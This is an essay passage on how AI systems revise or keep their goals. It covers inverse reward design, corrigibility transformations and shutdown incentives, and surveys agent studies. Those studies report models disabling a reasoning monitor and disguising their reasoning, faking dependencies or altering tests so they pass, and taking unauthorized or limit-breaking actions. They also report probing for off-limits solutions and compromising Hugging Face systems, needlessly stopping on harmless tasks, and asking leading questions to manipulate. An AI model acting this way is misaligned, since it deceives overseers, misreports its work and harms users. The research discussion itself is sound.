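Designers often write down an objective instead of demonstrating it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a robot should treat the written objective as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations she had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice has thought only about grass and dirt, and she rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then comes to some lava. Alice would have written the same reward function for a world without lava whether or not she minded lava, so the robot can't learn from it what she thinks of lava.

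They model the designer as likely to choose a reward function to the extent that it leads to good behaviour in the world she expects:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(*β* × *V*).

Here *V* is how well the robot would behave in that world, judged by the true reward, if it followed the written reward. The number *β* represents how skilled she is at writing reward functions. From this and its initial beliefs, the robot works out how likely each possible true reward is.

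The planner can reason the same way about the rot. When the woman told it to get the boat finished, she expected the remaining work to take 15 weekends and cost 5 in money. The planner considers two possibilities, that she loses nothing by giving up a weekend or that she loses 0.6. A finished boat is worth 40 either way.

| Value of finishing | Weekends cost her nothing | Weekends cost her 0.6 each |
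|---|---|---|
| As she expected: 15 weekends, 5 in money | 35 | 26 |
| With the rot: 75 weekends, 15 in money | 25 | −20 |

She would have given the same instruction in both cases, so the planner learns almost nothing from it about her weekends. Suppose it thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. Finding out about the rot then lowers the probability that she meant the instruction to apply from one to one half. The planner has learned that it is in a situation she didn't have in mind when she gave the instruction, but it has learned nothing about what she cares about, since the odds are still even.

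Carrying on is now worth 0.5 × 25 − 0.5 × 20 = 2.5 and stopping is worth 0, but asking her is worth 0.5 × 25 = 12.5. The planner would therefore give up as much as 10 to hear what she thinks of the weekends. A planner with a fixed function that omitted the weekends counted their addition as a loss of 25.

A robot that can't ask has to decide how to act when it is uncertain about its reward function. If it maximized the average reward across the plausible functions, it would carry on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had their robots choose the plan that did best under the worst plausible function, and a robot using that rule would stop. In simulations where lava covered 5 per cent of the map, these robots avoided it much better than robots that followed the written function literally. Both kinds of robot did worse when they had to classify each patch as a familiar kind of ground before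 evaluating it. The literal robots could then mistake lava for the target, and the cautious ones had more trouble inferring which reward functions were plausible.

This caution applies to everything unfamiliar, so a robot that avoids lava will also avoid a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect that asking the designer will be essential. They also admit the method works only if the robot's initial beliefs include something close to the true reward. If the planner had never considered that weekends might matter, it would have stayed just as sure of its instruction after discovering the rot.

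### Whether the planner has revised its end

Suppose the woman says the boat isn't worth 75 weekends, and the planner stops. It has given up the boat because the boat would take too much of her time, but the boat was only an instrumental end. The planner's final end, to give her what she wants, hasn't changed. Bostrom's remark that learning changes only a machine's beliefs about its goal is true of this design.

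Petersen discusses Bostrom's example of a machine whose goal is to realise the values described in a sealed envelope. The machine could completely revise its beliefs about those values and still have the same goal. Petersen is nevertheless willing to say that it learns a final value, because it makes a vague end more specific. That seems too generous, because the contents of the envelope are already settled and the machine is only trying to guess them. The woman settled something that had been open when she specified what "back on the water" meant.

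The woman may not have a settled preference for the planner to infer. She might need a month to decide how much her weekends matter, whereas assistance games usually assume that what she wants is fixed from the start. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values, much as Dewey thought the man buying a suit did. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a safe system must also allow for preferences with gaps. If these papers are right, a planner that pressed her for a figure would possibly get one she made up on the spot. In this arrangement the woman, if anyone, revises an end, and the planner can help by giving her the facts and time to think.

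Petersen warns that a machine that learns its goal might also engage in "thinkful wishing" and drift towards goals that are easier to satisfy. Suppose the planner can ask the woman either a neutral question or a leading one that she will always answer yes to, such as "You do still want your lovely boat, don't you?"

| How the planner values a question | Neutral | Leading |
|---|---|---|
| By what it now believes about her | 12.5 | 2.5 |
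| By what it will believe after she answers | 12.5 | 25 |

A planner that judges a question by the beliefs it will hold after the answer will ask a person a leading question and then believe that it is giving her what she wants. A designer can avoid this by having the planner judge each question by its present beliefs, which include the belief that her yes would not be evidence of what she wants. Petersen reports that Everitt and Hutter found an incentive of this kind in their own value learner and proposed a fix, but doubted that it would work in general.

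### Rebuilding a goal so that it accepts changes

In assistance games, the machine aims to give people what they want. Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* instead starts with a machine that may have almost any goal, and changes that goal so that the machine has no incentive to avoid updates sent through designated channels. Hudson calls such a goal corrigible.

In one example, a robot crossing a grid to reach a target passes a tile that may trigger a request to shut down. It could make a detour to press a button that disables such requests. Suppose the direct route is worth 10 on average if the robot refuses to shut down and 5 if it accepts, because half the time it will be shut down before it arrives. The detour is worth 8. Without any added rule or reward, the robot takes the direct route and refuses requests to shut down. If designers forbid it to refuse, it presses the button.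 If they reward it for accepting, it may go back to the tile to trigger more requests.

The transformation has four steps:

1. Give the agent a way to refuse any update at no cost, so that it never pays to press the button.
2. Have it predict how well each action would do by the old goal if it refused all updates.
3. Reward it with that predicted score as soon as it chooses the action, whether or not it refuses, and have it care about no later reward.
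4. Add a small bonus if it accepts updates.

With a bonus of 0.1, the scores become:

| Choice | Old goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button, refuse | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button, accept | 8 | 8.1 |

The robot now takes the direct route and accepts. Hudson proves that the transformation makes a goal corrigible as long as the original goal places no value on its own preservation. Until someone requests an update, the agent also achieves the original goal as well as it did before. This comparison assumes that other people and systems respond to the agent's actions in the same way whichever goal it has. An extended version covers any new agents that the agent creates, but designers have to know which of its actions would create agents that resist correction.

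The agent gets the same bonus for accepting the update whether it is 60 or 100 per cent sure that the update is a mistake. Its incentive to accept therefore doesn't depend on doubt, unlike deference in the off-switch game.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, giving them coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. They were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and have them shut down if it caught them planning to cheat. When Hudson instructed them to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent when Hudson gave them the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent. However, Hudson only described the goal in a prompt, so the test is weak evidence about what training on it would do.

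The models still cheated about 92 per cent of the time. They accepted being stopped but were no less willing to do what would get them stopped. Similarly, a planner with a transformed goal would obey if the woman told it to abandon the boat, but it would have no reason to tell her about the 75 weekends, because it chooses its actions as though no update will come. Hudson suggests that designers can include a duty to keep people informed in the original goal. This duty would be necessary because the planner could otherwise use up most of her weekends before she knew there was anything to correct.

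### When people's own ends change

If a machine can influence what people want, changing their wants may be easier than satisfying them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first one at −100, but it changes him, and he rates each later one at +100. Suppose he rates being left alone at 0. If the system adds up the ratings he gives at the time, converting him scores 100 over three rounds, compared with 0 for leaving him alone, even though the plan would have horrified him at the start.

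A system that always followed Bob's original preferences would leave him alone. But if he had been a conspiracy theorist when it learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories and would draw him back in if he lost interest. Such a system can also make people miserable. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served this ambition would urge him to become a poet and keep him in that life.

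The paper compares eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and finds that each either permits unwelcome influence or is too cautious. One of its own proposals would let a system act only if none of the person's possible selves would prefer that it had done nothing. Under this rule, the system would do nothing in Bob's case. The rule would also stop the planner from coaxing the woman into enjoying two years in the shed, since she would object now even if she were grateful later. But it could also stop a good teacher whose pupil might come to resent the lessons. The paper responds that people help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it, so machines may be able to do this acceptably too.

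### Who should do the revising

Wright and Sparks think Russell should have gone further, because people sometimes want things that aren't good. They agree that a machine should be uncertain about people's ends, but say he doesn't make clear what kind of uncertainty it needs. They argue that if machines responded to reasons for and against ends, this would explain both why uncertainty matters and what kind is needed. They don't claim that machines could be autonomous in Kant's sense, which requires a freedom that machines may never have.

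The main risk is that such a machine would reason badly and trust the result. In the off-switch game, a machine stops deferring once it estimates that people are more likely to be wrong than it is. A planner confident that it understood parenthood better than the woman did might cancel her oak and ignore her protests. Wright and Sparks could reply that a machine that reasoned well about ends would know how easy it is to be mistaken about them. That is probably true, but people need an off switch mainly for machines that reason badly.

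Hudson acknowledges that a corrigible system would let someone replace a goal that benefits everyone with one that serves private interests. *Corrigibility Transformation* proposes limiting who may send updates and which updates they may send, through voluntary commitments, regulation or oversight bodies. These limits seem necessary, but they make the machine's safety depend on whoever controls the updates.

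People may also disagree. If the woman owned the boat with her brother, each might exaggerate to sway the planner. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) warn that results from voting theory apply when a robot serves several people, who may have reason to mislead it. They study a version in which people show what they want through choices that have real consequences for them, so anyone who misleads the robot loses something by it. The brother, for example, would exaggerate his enthusiasm less if he had to prove it by spending his weekends in the shed.

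Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that machines follow standards suited to their roles instead of trying to satisfy anyone's preferences. Everyone with a stake in a role would negotiate its standards. A planner held to the standards of a good assistant would tell the woman about the 75 weekends whether or not she asked, and it wouldn't use leading questions. But people might not agree on the standards, or might agree on bad or incomplete ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that different systems can follow different standards, so people with different values don't have to settle on a single set. This reply addresses disagreement better than incompleteness, because negotiators, like designers, can't foresee every cost. They could, however, require an assistant to report any large cost that its user didn't expect, and that rule would have covered the rot even if no negotiator had foreseen it.

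## What current AI agents do when a task proves costly

Unlike the boat planner, which calculates what to do from an objective, most AI agents now in use are language models with access to tools such as a browser or a mailbox. A model first learns to predict text, and its developer then trains it further by rewarding some responses and penalizing others. This leaves it with dispositions, such as a tendency to finish what people ask for and to refuse certain requests. It then receives its task in written instructions. While it works, it doesn't calculate the reward it was trained on, and it usually receives none.

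An agent's end could be either its task or what training has disposed it to pursue. Developers try to shape those dispositions. Anthropic trains its model Claude using *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have and warns that Claude may not always live up to them.

OpenAI (2025) publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. The October 2025 version says that a model can limit the damage from its mistakes by controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty, staying within bounds and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects an agent with incomplete instructions to fill in details itself while carefully controlling its real-world effects. An agent restoring the boat could presumably choose the varnish without asking, but it should tell the woman about the rot.

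An agent that stops when a task proves costly may have reappraised its end and judged the task no longer worth doing. It may instead have read its instructions as never covering such a case, or it may have a trained habit of stopping whenever something looks risky. Researchers have rarely tested directly which explanation is right, so most of the evidence comes from experiments with other purposes.

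### Sunk costs

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's investment exercise to OpenAI's o4-mini. On average, the model gave these amounts of the second $20 million to the division that had received the first investment:

| Who made the first investment | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

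The model gave a failing division much less than the roughly $13 million that Staw's students gave. It gave slightly less again when it had made the original choice itself. This was a change of means, not ends, because the prompt set future earnings as the end throughout.

The model behaved differently when Barkett and colleagues cast it as an executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years. It gave the division an average of 69 per cent of a $50 million budget. But the character also owned stock options tied to the division and had a divorce and college fees to think about, so he had reasons to favour it besides past spending. The model was probably interpreting its instructions by playing the part it had been given.

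Barkett and colleagues also report that pairs of models deciding as equals put more money into the failing division in 99.2 per cent of runs. That figure is doubtful because the averages in their table are inconsistent. The two groups in this experiment have average shares of 0.462 and 0.992 for one division, which would give an overall average of about 0.73, but the overall average in the table is 0.487.

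Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. In comparable experiments with people, past investment raises the share who continue by about 35 percentage points. Bose used both textbook and invented cases, and sometimes told the model which effect was under study. Naming the effect makes the result more convincing, because it can lead this model to act out the expected result. In a conformity test, the model never went along with a group's obviously wrong answer when the prompt didn't name the test, but did so 83 per cent of the time when it did.

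These experiments describe past costs in a prompt. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, instead gave agents a record of ten unproductive searches. The agents could then search or open documents up to twelve more times to find an answer. For comparison, other runs began with an equally long record of neutral searches. The unproductive record made eight of nine models less likely to switch to a productive line of search. In seven of the eight, the switching rate fell by between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, switched in 87 per cent of runs after the neutral record and in 23.5 per cent after the unproductive one.

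Xiao and Yu detected no difference between describing the earlier work as the agent's own and describing it as someone else's. So self-justification, the usual explanation of Staw's result, doesn't seem to apply here. The agents seem to have continued a pattern in the record without reconsidering the question they were trying to answer.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested persistence with a fishing game. In each of 300 rounds, a player takes an offer of crab, octopus or fish. A full net earns a point, but a net holds only one kind of animal, so switching to another kind empties it. The researchers calculated how much better switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to continue. For an ideal player, this margin would be 0.

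| Player | How much better switching had to be | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched too rarely to be scored, leaving its first choice in only 10 of 40 runs and just once in each of those. As with the holes in Tileworld, each net was only a means of earning points, so the game shows how readily models give up an instrumental end. Some models are worse at this than people.

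### Side effects

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 per cent of 2,211 runs, the agent changed or sent something that the user hadn't authorized. For example, an agent asked to move a meeting might also send new invitations to outside partners. On ambiguous requests, such as forwarding an email when two matched the description, agents made the choice themselves 38.8 per cent of the time, although they were instructed to ask the user.

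The benchmark measures whether actions were authorized, not how much harm they did. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice harm to someone other than the user. In one task, a user asks an agent to handle a colleague's request to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page says the hot tub is at 40 °C, and another says she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Each task also has a harmless version, in which the tub might be at 32 °C, and one in which the user's instructions state the danger.

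Some of the agents ran with "thinking", which means the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. The figures below are percentages of runs.

| Agent | Harmful action, danger only on screen | Harmful action, user states danger | Harmless version completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, no thinking | 91.6 | 10.9 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, high thinking | 47.3 | 1.6 | 95.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, high thinking | 17.5 | 1.1 | 93.0 |
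| GPT-6.1-sol, low effort | 3.6 | 0.0 | 83.6 |
| Claude Opus 5, no thinking | 0.7 | 0.0 | 65.5 |

The harmless version of a task removes the danger, as a plank would remove the obstacle for Dewey's walker, and so shows whether the agent still pursues the task. The DeepSeek agent usually avoided the harmful booking but made the booking when it was safe, so it was responding to the danger and hadn't become less willing to do the task. Claude Opus 5 almost never did the harm, but with thinking turned off it also stopped before completing 32.5 per cent of the harmless tasks, so some of its caution looks like a trained habit of stopping.

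Many agents went ahead even though they could recognize the harm. When Zhou and colleagues showed thinking models the same pages and asked whether to proceed, the models answered no in 90 to 97 per cent of the harmful cases. When the models acted on those pages themselves, they still did the harm in 18 to 51 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 often wrote down the conflict before confirming the booking.

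Whether the agents did the harm depended heavily on where they read the warning. With thinking turned off, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did the harm in 58.3 per cent of runs when the warning was in the colleague's email, but in only 14.4 per cent when the user quoted the colleague's sentence in the instructions. The danger to Mei was the same in both cases, so the results fit poorly with the idea that the agents weighed the danger and accepted it, as a person who did the same would seem to have done. The drop is better evidence of how agents interpret instructions than of how they value ends.

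### Tasks that are too expensive or impossible

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test with price caps and other limits unrelated to safety. For example, a page might set a £250 limit on tours when the requested tour cost more. DeepSeek's agent broke such limits in every run with thinking turned off and in 92.6 per cent of runs with it on. When the user stated the limit, the agent still broke it in 61.0 per cent of runs with thinking off and 38.5 per cent with it on. It often seems to have treated a budget as a preference that the request could override rather than as a reason to abandon the purchase.

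Agents are also poor at stopping when more work is unlikely to help. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions to answer with a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. The agents could take eight actions. The researchers recorded some agents' judgements of the search results, and those agents called the broken tool's results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents usually kept searching and gave an answer on at most 7 per cent of questions.

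The agents would have done better to stop and answer at that point. Three smaller models were correct 15 to 17 per cent of the time when made to answer then, and at most 7 per cent of the time when they continued. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions. It got 114 right when forced to answer, but answered only one on its own.

Zhang and colleagues tried telling the agents about the costs. When they stated a limit of eight actions, the smaller models waited until the eighth to answer, and when they doubled the limit, the models waited until the sixteenth. A penalty of 0.05 per search, against a reward of 1 for a correct answer, didn't make the smaller models stop any sooner. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the penalty, but then answered almost every question regardless of what it had found. None of these agents reconsidered the goal of answering correctly. They either kept using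 a means they had themselves judged useless or stopped without regard to the evidence. The reliable fix was software that, after five useless results, blocked every action except answering.

A task can also be impossible. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) tested agents on setting up software that required a package they couldn't legitimately obtain. They could make the software's tests pass only by inventing a substitute for the package or changing the tests. Qwen3.5 Plus, running in an existing system called SetupX, did this in all 16 runs that had no rule against it, and in 15 of 24 runs with a rule that prohibited it and told the agent to report the problem instead.

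Matter then built a simpler system with a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report. Neither Qwen3.5-Plus nor GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in any of 16 runs. This is promising but far from conclusive, because even if the true rate of cheating were one in six, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 16 runs. The simpler system also differed from SetupX in other ways. In a third system, Repo2Run, the same remedy worked only after Matter replaced the prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing tests.

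Aristotle's doctor gives up when a step proves impossible, but many of these agents changed what counted as success. They seem to have interpreted "set up the software" as "make the tests pass". When they had an approved way to report failure, they could stop and still follow their instructions. Reporting failure is a useful habit for an agent, but it doesn't involve judging whether the software is worth setting up.

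### Goals over long runs

An agent shows goal drift when it gradually departs from the goal in its instructions. In an early study, *Technical Report* (2025), every agent drifted to some degree. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with newer models. Its agents managed an investment fund and had to maximize profits, while messages urged them to reduce emissions instead. The study measured drift, in effect, as the share of the money in stocks that served the other goal. The older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

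The newer models were less reliable when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal, but Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking generally continued in the wrong direction. These two seem to have continued a pattern in the record, as in Xiao and Yu's experiment. The messages probably hadn't persuaded them that emissions mattered more, since they resisted the same kind of pressure when they started afresh.

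In another test, Menon and colleagues had each agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal. GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking, while Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking kept seeking profit. The agents that kept seeking profit may not have noticed the new instructions, so the result is not clear evidence of the goal preservation that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that people's power to override an agent is a cost to any agent that treats its goal as settled, but accepts that nobody knows whether today's leading models represent being shut down as a cost.

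Behaviour that researchers count as drift can also be a reasonable response to the harm a task causes. In another of Menon and colleagues' tests, agents had to put insured patients first in an emergency room, where each critical patient had a 20 per cent chance of dying at every step. An agent that started putting the sickest patients first would count as drifting, though a person who did the same would probably say she had seen the harm the rule was doing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that evaluators still have no general criterion for telling drift from acceptable adaptation.

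*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) comes closer to showing agents acting on ends of their own. GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 were more likely to break an instruction when it conflicted with values they held strongly, such as security and privacy. They broke instructions more often under pressure and as the record of their work grew longer. If training gave them those values, the agents may have changed how much weight they gave an instruction relative to an end they already had. But some models also broke rules that protected privacy under sustained pressure, so their behaviour didn't always follow their values.

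In ordinary long projects, agents may depart from a plan while still working toward the goal. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) had agents build browser games over several hours and around a thousand model calls. In the last quarter of large projects, GPT-6.1-sol followed its original plan 91.4 per cent of the time, down from 100 per cent, but all of its work still served the current goal. Most departures came from work approved after the agent made its plan. The agents were adapting their means to updated instructions and showed no sign of having reconsidered whether the game was worth building.

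### Going further than the task allowed

Agents that persist with a task can still disregard limits on how they do it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made progress on long computer tasks but often caused harmful side effects. In one case, an agent used up all of a computer's storage. When stuck, the agents tended to force their way forward rather than pause or ask for help.

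Agents have behaved similarly outside published benchmarks. According to Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards*, OpenAI reported that a model built to work for long periods had published results where it wasn't supposed to and tried to obtain off-limits solutions. OpenAI paused the model's deployment and developed further protections. Matter cites a case in which agents with tasks that were impossible as configured looked for workarounds and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a large AI platform.

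These agents continued their tasks when they should have stopped or asked. They may have interpreted the limits as obstacles to the task instead of as part of it, or training may have given them a strong habit of finishing. The reports don't show which. Developers could accidentally encourage such a habit by rewarding only completion. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) points out that completion scores count an early stop as a failure, even though an agent is sometimes right to pause and ask the user. On these scores, an agent that phoned the woman about the rot and waited for her answer would do no better than one that gave up.
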